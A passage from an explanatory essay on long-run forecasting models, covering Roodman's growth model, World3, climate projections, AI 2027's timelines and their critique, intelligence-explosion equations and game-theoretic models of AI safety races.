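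In Roodman's model, as in von Foerster's, the growth of output depends on its current level, but random shocks also push output up or down at every moment. The shocks have lasting effects because later growth starts from the level they leave behind. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and got a distribution of explosion dates with a median of 2047.

Roodman's model handles shocks better than von Foerster's, which treated every departure from the curve as a temporary error. In Roodman's model, a plague or a boom changes all later growth. Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what came next. Growth was faster than forecast during the Industrial Revolution and slower than forecast in recent decades.

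We don't know the outcome yet, but we can compare growth along the way with the predicted path. If output follows the 1/(*t*₀ − *t*)² path, its annual growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left until *t*₀. An explosion in 2047 would therefore require growth of about 10 percent a year in 2027 and 20 percent in 2037. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year. This gap does not refute Roodman's model, which allows for slow periods, but each slow year makes the likely date later.

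Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the model's prediction of it as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources. He thought the main lesson of the model was that long-run growth is unstable. That claim is easier to defend than the predicted date of infinite output, but much harder to test.

### World3 and the limits to growth

The engineer Jay Forrester published a computer model of the world, World2, in his book *World Dynamics* in 1971. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Donella and Dennis Meadows, developed it into World3 and presented the results in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972.

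World3 links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources through feedback loops. For example, industry produces the capital for more industry, but it also uses up resources, so extracting the rest takes more and more of that capital. Its developers set the parameters using both statistics and judgement, so that a run starting in 1900 roughly matched history up to 1970. In the "standard run", which assumed that these relationships would not change, industrial output and food per person fell in the first decades of the 21st century, and population fell later. The developers also published runs with different assumptions, and did not present any run as an exact forecast.

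In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not drawn the relationships in the forerunner, World2, from data. For example, a higher material standard of living makes World2's population grow faster, because it reduces deaths more than births. In the data, the populations of richer countries grow more slowly. Nordhaus also showed that the model's collapse depended on leaving out technical progress and the substitution of other inputs for scarce resources.

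Forrester and two colleagues, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass, replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the link between living standards and population growth. The link describes the effect of living standards when food, crowding and pollution stay the same, but all of these differ between rich and poor countries. The data across countries can therefore show the opposite relationship even if the link is correct. This fair statistical argument weakens Nordhaus's claim that the data contradicted the link. But it also means that country comparisons cannot easily confirm the link, so his complaint about missing evidence was still reasonable.

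Graham Turner compared World3 with thirty years of data in 2008 and found that the standard run matched the data well, and better than a run with extensive new technology or one in which governments stabilised population and industry. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used newer data and found that the closest runs were instead the one with extensive technology and one that doubled the initial stock of resources. The world still collapses in the run with doubled resources, but from pollution, while in the technology run growth stops and some variables decline without a collapse.

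These comparisons provide little evidence about whether a collapse is coming, because the runs follow similar paths until about 2020 and clearly diverge only after that. Herrington acknowledged this. A match with data up to 2019 is therefore about as likely if the world is heading for collapse as if it is not. The most important difference between the runs is also hard to observe, because statisticians can count the copper and oil that people extract but can only guess how much the Earth will eventually yield.

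Turner's poor match for the stabilised world is also limited evidence about World3's accuracy, because that run assumes policies that governments never adopted. The mismatch doesn't show whether World3 would have predicted the effects of those policies correctly.

Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted World3's parameters to fit data from recent decades. The adjusted model fit the data better but still ended in overshoot and collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later. The collapse comes after the period the data cover, so belief in it has to be based on the model's equations.

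### Where climate models succeeded

Climate models have a much better record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten were consistent with the warming that followed.

A climate projection can be wrong because the modeller misjudged how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases or because they assumed the wrong emissions. Hausfather and colleagues separated these two errors by dividing each projected temperature change by the modeller's assumed change in forcing, which is the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the Earth's energy balance. They did the same for the observed changes and compared the ratios.

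Suppose a model projected that the world would warm by 0.3 degrees a decade as forcing rose by 0.6 units, but it actually warmed by 0.2 degrees as forcing rose by 0.4 units. The model projected 50% too much warming because it overestimated emissions. It was right about how the climate responds to forcing, since the world warmed by 0.5 degrees per unit of forcing, as projected.

Judged by how much warming they predicted for a given change in forcing, 14 of 17 past climate projections were consistent with observations. The middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 projection overstated warming by about half, mostly because forcing grew more slowly than he had assumed, though his critics had blamed the climate physics.

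Forecasters could grade AI models in a similar way. A forecaster might assume that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 4.5 points with each doubling of training computation, and expect six doublings, for a gain of 27 points. If developers managed only four doublings and the index rose by 18 points, the forecaster would have been right about how capability responds to computing power but wrong about investment. Others can check this only if modellers publish their assumed inputs along with their predicted dates.

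Climate modellers also had advantages that people modelling AI development lack. They could rely on physics that laboratories had tested independently of the climate record, and they were predicting temperature, which has a fixed unit. AI benchmarks may reach their ceiling within a few years, and outsiders can't measure how much research AI systems do inside a company, whereas anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air. The greenhouse effect also works the same way now as it did in the 1980s, but models of an intelligence explosion predict what happens after AI replaces the researchers whose work produced all the earlier data.

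Even in climate science, the worst errors came from the part that depends on human decisions. Such decisions, including those about investment, regulation and research strategy, are a much larger part of an AI model. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to examine influential AI models as thoroughly as climate models, and to compare their predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. That would expose errors sooner, but AI models would still have no equivalent of the physics that climate models are based on.

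### The record on AI so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI development month by month. In it, AI systems outperform the best human programmers in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had AI systems scoring 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the best score that summer was about 75 percent.

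The group graded its own predictions, but they were specific and made in advance, and the grade it published was unflattering. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the 23 months from publication to superhuman programmers would become about 35, moving their arrival from March 2027 to about March 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario, AI speeds up its own development. The 2025 results mostly test the period before that effect becomes strong, so they count against the scenario's early timetable but cannot show whether the later acceleration will occur.

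Other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments, to predict AI's progress on several benchmarks. In 2025 it found that both groups had underestimated that progress. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

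So a strong record in other fields did not carry over to AI benchmarks, and knowing about AI helped only somewhat. This evidence comes from only four questions, which are related because the same advances raise scores on several tests at once. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term existential risk, so short-term accuracy is not enough to decide whose views about the distant future to believe.

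Estimates of when AGI will arrive have been unstable too. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The median for full automation of labour moved by 48 years over the same period. A forecast that moves this much in a year was probably never a good basis for a plan that depends on the date, even though new evidence can justify a large revision.

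Evidence on the accuracy of forecasts over decades is rare because it takes decades to collect. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

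The study by Tetlock and colleagues gives some hope that expertise can help over long periods. But they deliberately chose to study things that change slowly and rarely, so that a forecaster who expected no change would usually be right. Someone who expected little change in AI since 2020 would have done very badly.

Even a forecast with a known record can mislead if people aren't told how large its error usually is. In 1997 forecasters predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Residents felt reassured because they had survived a crest of 48.8 feet in 1979. The river reached 54 feet and caused two billion dollars of damage. Pielke notes that an error of about 10 percent was normal for such forecasts. Nobody knows the normal error for a twenty-year AI forecast, so a single predicted year deserves even less confidence than the 49-foot forecast did.

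### When a forecast changes what happens

The river would have crested at 54 feet whatever the forecasters said. But AI developers read forecasts about AI, so these forecasts may be reflexive, meaning that publishing them changes the outcomes they describe.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped to make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chip companies later wrote shared roadmaps that set targets and dates for each part of the manufacturing process. A company that fell behind had good reason to spend more, since its suppliers and competitors were working to the same timetable. The trend's long success is therefore evidence about the industry's coordination as well as about physics, and it does not show how chips would have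 developed if nobody had believed the forecast.

Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose that an AI disaster has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody responds, and that every 10 points of published probability lead to precautions that reduce the chance by 5 points. If a forecaster publishes 60 percent, the real chance falls to 30. If she publishes 30 percent, people do less and the real chance is 45. Only a forecast of 40 percent comes true as published:

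*p* = 60 − 0.5*p*, so *p* = 40

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react. A forecaster who publishes a 60 percent risk may look badly calibrated later if people take precautions, even if 60 percent was exactly the risk without them.

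Von Foerster's forecast that the population would become infinite in 2026 may belong here, though TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe it would happen. Rocha's reply to Birchenall, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), argues that von Foerster's paper was really about how a society could regulate itself. Von Foerster's paper called for a "peoplo-stat" to keep the population constant, which meant cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

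Contraception, schooling and city life are much more plausible causes of the decline in growth than the paper's warning, which appeared only three years before growth peaked. Crediting a warning with preventing a disaster requires showing who acted on it and what they would otherwise have done.

There is more evidence of influence for the models behind *The Limits to Growth*, and it is not reassuring. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced how Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, learned of related population models on a visit to Europe in 1978 and then produced projections that helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy. Chinese birth rates had already fallen steeply in the 1970s. Historians disagree about how much the projections mattered, but the case shows that governments can act on a long-run model decades before anyone can check it.

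Forecasts about AI could help bring about what they predict by attracting investment, or help prevent it by prompting governments to act. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), a report on a Vienna conference held for von Foerster's date, adds that warnings about AI may advertise its power. The same forecast could then attract both investment and regulation, which would make its eventual success or failure hard to interpret.

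Conditional forecasts reduce the problem. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a government judge whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how a forecast changes under different investment levels, strategies or diplomatic agreements. A modeller might publish one probability for a world where computing power keeps growing at its current rate and another for a world where governments limit it. Once the forecast date has passed, others can check which condition held and grade the forecast for that condition.

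## Robustness: whether a result survives a change of assumptions

Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years allowed for errors in his parameters, but his forecast failed because of an error in the model's structure. Modellers can look for such weak points before the outcome is known by changing an assumption and checking whether the result still holds. Robustness analysis changes the model's structure, whereas sensitivity analysis changes its parameters to find out which ones affect the output most.

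### Changing the numbers

The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their best-guess values. The table does this for the 17-month example of the Jones equation and then changes both parameters together.

| λ | β | Time to a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.15 | 1.01 | 44 months |
| 1.40 | 1.26 | 44 months |
| 1.15 | 1.26 | Never |

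A modeller who varied one parameter at a time would see only the first three rows and conclude that the speed-up comes sooner or later, whichever parameter is wrong. But if both are wrong, β is larger than λ, so progress slows down, with each doubling of software quality taking 8 percent longer than the one before.

Varying one parameter at a time misses more combinations as the number of parameters grows. Ten parameters that can each take a low, middle or high value have 59,049 combinations. Starting with every parameter at its middle value and changing one at a time covers only 21 of them, and never tests two changes together. Davidson, in his 2023 takeoff model, and Tadepalli, in a separate model, avoided this by drawing the parameters at random in every run.

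Random draws can mislead too if the computer draws each parameter separately. Ho and Whitfill's data constrain the ratio of λ to β much more tightly than either value alone. Separate draws would often combine a high λ with a low β, even where the data count against that ratio. Every run also uses the same equation, so adding more runs can't show what would happen if the equation were wrong.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

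In the fully automated Jones equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined how much this depends on the form of the equation. He started from a more general one:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*)

Here *f* can be any rule that gives the speed of improvement at each level of *A*, as long as the speed is always above zero. At speed *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives

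*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, *A* becomes infinite at time *t*\*. If the integral is infinite, *A* eventually passes every level but is finite at all times.

In the 17-month example, *f*(*A*) is *cA*^1.39, where *c* is the starting growth rate of about 13.5 percent a month. With *A*₀ = 1, the integral is 1/(0.39*c*), or 19 months, which matches the date found earlier by adding up the doublings.

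If *f*(*A*) is *cA* log *A*, the growth rate is *c* log *A*, which rises with *A*, so growth is faster than exponential. But there is no singularity, because the integral up to *A* grows like log(log *A*), which increases extremely slowly but without limit. If *A* starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, *A* is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, which is still finite.

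| Speed of improvement | How *A* grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Exponentially | No |
| *A* log *A* | Its logarithm grows exponentially | No |
| *A* (log *A*)² | Faster than any hyperbolic curve | Yes |
| *A*^1.39 | Along a hyperbolic curve | Yes |

Ord suggests that the *A* log *A* rule, where *A* is the number of AI researchers, could arise if researchers learn from each other, so that each one's productivity rises slightly as *A* grows, in proportion to log *A*. He admits that this case is narrow, and that the rule would no longer hold if ideas had a modest tendency to get harder to find.

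Still, the example shows that a local measurement can establish little. One proposed test for a singularity measures the percentage change in the speed of improvement for each 1 percent change in *A*. Under the *A* log *A* rule, this ratio is 1.39 when *A* is 13, the same as in the 17-month example. It falls to 1.14 when *A* is 1,000 and 1.07 when *A* is a million, but it never reaches 1. An observer could therefore measure a ratio above 1 indefinitely without any singularity ahead. Ord regards such a measurement as some evidence for an explosion, but thinks it can't confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the form of *f*.

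### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord's more important argument concerns the generation time, which is the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Better AI helps with research only after somebody has designed, trained and deployed it. The Jones equation leaves out this delay, as if every improvement sped up research immediately.

Suppose one loop takes six months, *A* starts at 2, and each loop adds *A*² to *A*. Then *A* is 6 after six months, 42 after a year, 1,806 after 18 months and about 3.3 million after two years. In the corresponding smooth equation, *A* grows at a rate of *A*² per six months and becomes infinite after three months.

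With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of loops fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. So *A* cannot become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. The same holds if the loops get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

A singularity requires the loops to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into a year. If they instead take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the nth loop taking 6/n months, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the lengths of the loops add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. A constant gain of 1 per loop is enough if the loops shorten fast enough.

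A minimum loop time makes a big difference to the 17-month example. Suppose that each loop doubles software quality once. The first loop takes 4.5 months, so a tenfold speed-up requires loops of under two weeks. If no loop can take less than a month, they reach that limit after six doublings, in about month 15. Software then doubles every month, which is 4.5 times the starting pace, and the tenfold speed-up never happens. If the minimum is three months, roughly the length of a large training run today, the pace never exceeds 1.5 times the starting one. Progress could be faster if later loops achieved more than one doubling each, but there would still be no singularity.

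Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but such quick loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains if everything else stayed the same. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while the loops shorten, settle into much faster exponential growth, and eventually level off.

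This change of structure removes the singularity, but automated research could still speed up progress for a while. People who use the Jones equation never expected software to become infinite, so the loss of the singularity does not refute them. A minimum generation time matters more to them because it could end the acceleration long before a tenfold speed-up. But Ord warns that AI could be dangerous even without such a curve, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

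Unlike the highest possible quality of software, generation times are something a laboratory can measure today. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report them.

### Changing the measure

The choice of variable is part of a model's structure too. Replacing *A* with its logarithm can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm goes to infinity on the same date as *A*.

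Other changes of measure can remove an infinite value. Suppose that an AI system's success rate on a type of task rises from 90 percent to 99 percent, then to 99.9 percent, and then to 100 percent. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and then becomes infinite, although the success rate has risen by only ten percentage points. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but it might still lack other abilities that people have. A forecast of an infinite time horizon could therefore be right even if no intelligence explosion occurs.

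### Letting the loser keep part of the prize

Han and colleagues' race gives the whole prize to the team that finishes first. Real companies that come second often keep some of the customers. To see how much this matters, let a safe team that loses to an unsafe one keep a share *h* of the prize. Assume for now that a disaster destroys both teams' shares, and that the race ends when the unsafe team finishes. Ignoring the smaller amounts as before, the payoffs per round are:

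| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | *B*/(2*W*) | (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *h* × *sB*/*W* |
| Unsafe team | (1 − *p*ᵣ) × (1 − *h*) × *sB*/*W* | (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *sB*/(2*W*) |

Two safe teams still split the prize equally, and so do two unsafe ones. Safety is therefore still better for all teams when *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33 with *s* = 1.5. But safety now spreads by imitation when

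*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(*s*(3 − 4*h*))

If *h* is 0, the threshold keeps its original value of about 0.78. If *h* is 0.25, it falls to 0.67. At a disaster probability of 0.7 in an evenly split population, an unsafe team earns about 34 per round and a safe one about 25 when *h* is 0. When *h* is 0.25, the unsafe team earns about 28 and the safe one about 31, so teams copy the safe one. If *h* is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the dilemma zone disappears.

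The result also depends on whom a disaster harms. Han and colleagues found that in short races it made no difference whether a disaster also harmed a safe rival. That is correct when the loser gets nothing, but not when the loser keeps a share. The table gives the disaster probability above which safety spreads, with *s* = 1.5.

| Share *h* that a losing safe team keeps | A disaster destroys both shares | A disaster destroys only the unsafe team's share |
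|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

In the right-hand column, the dilemma already disappears at a share of 0.4. A safe team would get this share if the two teams divided the prize in proportion to their speeds, which is how the model divides the income from existing products. With larger shares, safety spreads even at some risk levels where the teams would earn more by being unsafe.

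Han and colleagues tested their short-race results against different intensities of selection, more teams, shared disasters and longer penalties for getting caught. They reasonably called the results robust to those changes, but every test kept the rule that an unsafe winner leaves a safe rival with none of the prize. A regulator who wants to know whether real developers face the dilemma should therefore find out how much of the market companies have kept when a rival released a product first.

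### Races on networks

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Theodor Cimpeanu, Han and colleagues changed who competes with whom by having each team race against and copy only its neighbours in a network. They also left out conditionally safe teams and simulated only teams that are always safe or always unsafe.

They first put 1,024 teams on a square grid, where each had four neighbours. This hardly changed the results. They then tried scale-free networks of 1,000 teams, in which most teams have only a few neighbours but a few teams, called hubs, have many. In short races, safety now spread in much of the dilemma zone, particularly at its higher disaster probabilities. It spread even more when a team's neighbours were often neighbours of each other. At the low end of the dilemma zone, the network didn't help safety spread.

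The payoffs show why hubs could matter. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a team earns 60 per round if it is unsafe against a safe rival, 50 if both are safe and 30 if both are unsafe. An unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours therefore earns 2,400. Its neighbours copy it because it earns so much, and once they are all unsafe, it earns only 1,200. A safe hub earns 2,000 once its neighbours have all copied it, so its success lasts.

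This argument requires a team with 40 neighbours to collect 40 payoffs. Cimpeanu and colleagues also divided each team's total by its number of neighbours, as might be appropriate if every relationship takes resources to maintain. Most of the benefit disappeared, and the results again resembled those for the grid. So most of the benefit arises only if the teams with many more rivals than others also earn much more.

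The choice of network structure affects the policy advice. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made a small number of hubs permanently safe in the dilemma zone, many other teams became safe too. Doing the same to some teams in a population without hubs had very little effect. A regulator who assumed a scale-free network would therefore concentrate on a few well-connected developers, but under the original model would have to change the behaviour of far more. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that more varied networks could reduce the need for regulation. This may apply to the thousands of companies that build AI products, but the handful of companies at the frontier mostly compete directly, which is closer to the original model.

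### Whether agreement between models is evidence

Other results keep appearing as modellers change their assumptions. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that such agreement is valuable, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He reasoned that every model contains false simplifications, so one can never be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. He therefore recommended building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and seeing whether they lead to similar results.

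His example was the claim that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One of his models had two separate habitats, another had a continuous range of conditions, and a third followed the inheritance of a single gene. All three supported the claim.

Levins also gave an example of two models whose agreement was misleading because it came from a shared, questionable assumption. In the standard equation for a population with limited resources, faster reproduction leads to a smaller average population when conditions vary. A model of many predators and prey gives the same result. But in both models, the parameter that speeds up reproduction also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which nobody had intended. Adding outside predators to the standard equation can reverse the result.

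The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to treating agreement among models as evidence of truth in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins sets out their argument as three cases. If we know that one of the models is true, and all of them imply a result, then the result is true. If we know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement does not prove the result. The first case never applies to models of AI, because we know that they simplify.

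Levins replied that sorting models into true and false ones is a mistake, because models are partly true and partly false. Each model in a set combines a common core with a part that varies. If the result follows whichever plausible version of the varying part we add, it probably comes from the core. We still need observation to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

Michael Weisberg developed a similar reply in 2006, arguing that robustness analysis supports the conditional claim that the result will follow if the common causal structure is present and nothing else interferes. We still need data to establish whether the structure is present in a particular case. In 2010 Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended the method for economics, where modellers often add assumptions only to make the mathematics solvable. Replacing these assumptions one after another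 reduces the chance that one of them produced the result. This provides no new data about the economy, but it can make existing evidence for the models' shared core count more strongly in favour of the result.

These replies answer the objection as long as nobody treats agreement among models as a substitute for evidence about the core assumptions they share. They also give a way to examine growth models of AI, many of which share the Jones equation. The next table changes one part of the 17-month example at a time and keeps the core assumptions that AI does all the research and that better software increases research effort.

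| Change | Does progress accelerate at first? | Tenfold speed-up | Infinite software quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Month 17 | Month 19 |
| Discoveries arrive at random, and each doubles software quality | Yes, on average | Month 17 on average | Month 19 on average |
| Software can become at most a thousand times better | Yes | Never | Never |
| Each loop doubles software quality and takes at least a month | Yes | Never | Never |

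The early acceleration appears in every row, so it seems to come from the core assumptions rather than a detail. The tenfold speed-up and the singularity depend on details that nobody has measured. But even the early acceleration is conditional on the core assumptions being right. It would not last if AI could never do more than half of all research tasks, or if better software were useless without more chips.

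Agreement among these models is also no evidence for the Jones equation. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the equation fails once AI does the research. If ten models use it and all predict an explosion, there is still a 30 percent chance that all ten rely on an equation that fails. If each model instead had its own independent foundation, with a 30 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten foundations failed would be about six in a million. The number of models that agree is therefore much less informative than the number of separate foundations they have.

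A simulation without the Jones equation would be a more independent check. It could model individual experiments and training runs, each with the time and computing power it takes in a real laboratory, and let AI systems do a growing share of the work. If progress still accelerated, the result would no longer depend on an equation that economists have tested only against slow growth.

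## Apparent rigour: telling a working formalism from a decorative one

Mathematics has only apparent rigour when it lends authority to a conclusion without limiting what that conclusion could be. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI will replace human programmers in 2027. She could write an equation with six parameters that nobody has measured, and adjust them until the equation gives 2027. Many readers would take the equation more seriously than a plain statement of her belief, although it adds no evidence.

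A working formalism limits what its users can conclude. Anyone who accepts the payoffs in Han and colleagues' short race must also accept that safety spreads by imitation only when the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), even if they had hoped for a lower threshold. Few people could have guessed that formula from a description of the race.

### Mathiness, climate economics and model-land

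The economist Paul Romer introduced the word "mathiness" in a 2015 article on growth theory to describe writing that mixes words and symbols but links them loosely, so a reader can slip from a statement about equations to a statement about the world. His example of good practice was Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which "capital" is a variable in an equation but also refers to machines and buildings that people can observe. One of his bad examples was a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott with an input called "location". He thought the word had none of its established meanings in their equations.

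Romer had a stake in this dispute, because the papers he criticised competed with his own theory of growth. But a reader can check for loose links without knowing anyone's motives. A growth model of AI has a loose link if "software quality" means in one sentence that training an AI takes less compute, and in the next that running it does.

Robert Pindyck made a different complaint in 2013 about the models that economists use to put a price on climate damage. He asked in his article's title what these models tell us, and began the abstract with the answer "Very little." He objected that modellers choose some of the most important inputs almost freely. One is the discount rate, which determines how much future damage counts today. At a rate of 1 percent a year, 100 dollars of damage a century from now counts as 37 dollars, compared with 76 cents at 5 percent.

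Another example is the formula that turns warming into economic loss. In one version of William Nordhaus's formula, the world loses about 1 percent of its output at 2 degrees of warming and 8 percent at 6 degrees. Martin Weitzman added a steeper term, which leaves the loss at 2 degrees almost unchanged but raises it to 50 percent at 6 degrees. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6 degrees of warming, so no data can show which formula is right. Pindyck went further in 2017, arguing that a modeller can get almost any result and that the models give a false impression of knowledge. He preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of very bad outcomes.

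Defenders of the models replied in the same journal that year. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock pointed to the needs of regulators. American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and an agency that leaves out climate damage in effect values it at zero. A federal appeals court rejected a fuel-economy rule in 2007 partly because the agency had done this. John Weyant argued that the models are most useful for showing how parts of the problem interact. Pindyck's alternative also depends on uncertain judgements, which come from experts instead of being built into equations. The defenders made a good case for having an estimate, but regulators' need for one doesn't make it more accurate.

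"Escape from Model-Land" (2019), by Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, describes the mistake of treating a model's probabilities as real ones. Model-land is an imaginary place where the model is perfect, so if 30 percent of simulations end in disaster, the real chance of disaster is 30 percent. The paper gives two ways out. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. Where that is impossible, experts can judge how far the model falls short, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did in its 2013 report. About 90 percent of its models' results for late-century warming fell within a certain range, but the panel put the chance that actual warming would fall there at only 66 percent or more. Modellers of AI in 2040 have to rely on the same kind of judgement until outcomes arrive.

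### How *AI 2027* turned time horizons into a date

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* with code and several technical appendices. One appendix, the *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027.

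In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym examined the appendix and its roughly 300 lines of code. As titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, explains, the simpler of its two methods has five steps:

1. Start with the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, which the forecasters put at 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.
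3. Extend the trend until it reaches that horizon. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. In a little under half of the simulations, each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and in most of the others the doubling time stays constant.
4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the total wait, because AI will speed up its own development along the way.

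A computer repeats this many times with randomly drawn parameters. With Lifland's parameters, the median arrival date was August 2027.

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. The table shows how long step 3 takes on each kind of curve, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | With a constant doubling time | With shortening doublings |
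|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the necessary horizon by a factor of 80, but if each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, this changes the date by only about eight months. On the same curve, the horizon grows from ten years to a trillion years in only another eight months.

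### A curve that ignores where it starts

The shortening curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, because the time it takes depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shortening. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. titotal reports that the most common arrival date stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median probably moved because of the simulations with a constant doubling time, where the change adds 36 doublings, or more than 13 years.

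The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, answers that the test should have changed the first doubling time as well as the starting horizon. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, think that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a much shorter starting horizon requires a much longer first doubling. By this rule, a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double, and the curve would reach infinity about 160 years later than in the original forecast.

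This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't justify the figure of 10 percent. The forecasters had used that figure in every accelerating simulation, without a range. Lifland's ten-year horizon arrives after 37 months with a shortening of 10 percent, but it would arrive after 51 months with 5 percent and after 28 with 15 percent. The starting horizon had no range either, but that matters less because even a twofold error there shifts the date by only one doubling time. Lifland gave the rate of shortening a range in a June 2025 update.

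One of the forecasters' arguments for acceleration was that companies now release AI systems sooner after training than they used to. titotal pointed out that this counts against acceleration. If GPT-4 existed for months before its release and newer systems did not, the real gap between them is longer than the release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looks. The AI Futures Project accepted that the argument was flawed.

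The project still defends two other arguments for acceleration. First, an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Second, long projects also depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Once AI has these skills, extending its time horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two. The project now thinks it should have given acceleration more weight than its original 45 percent.

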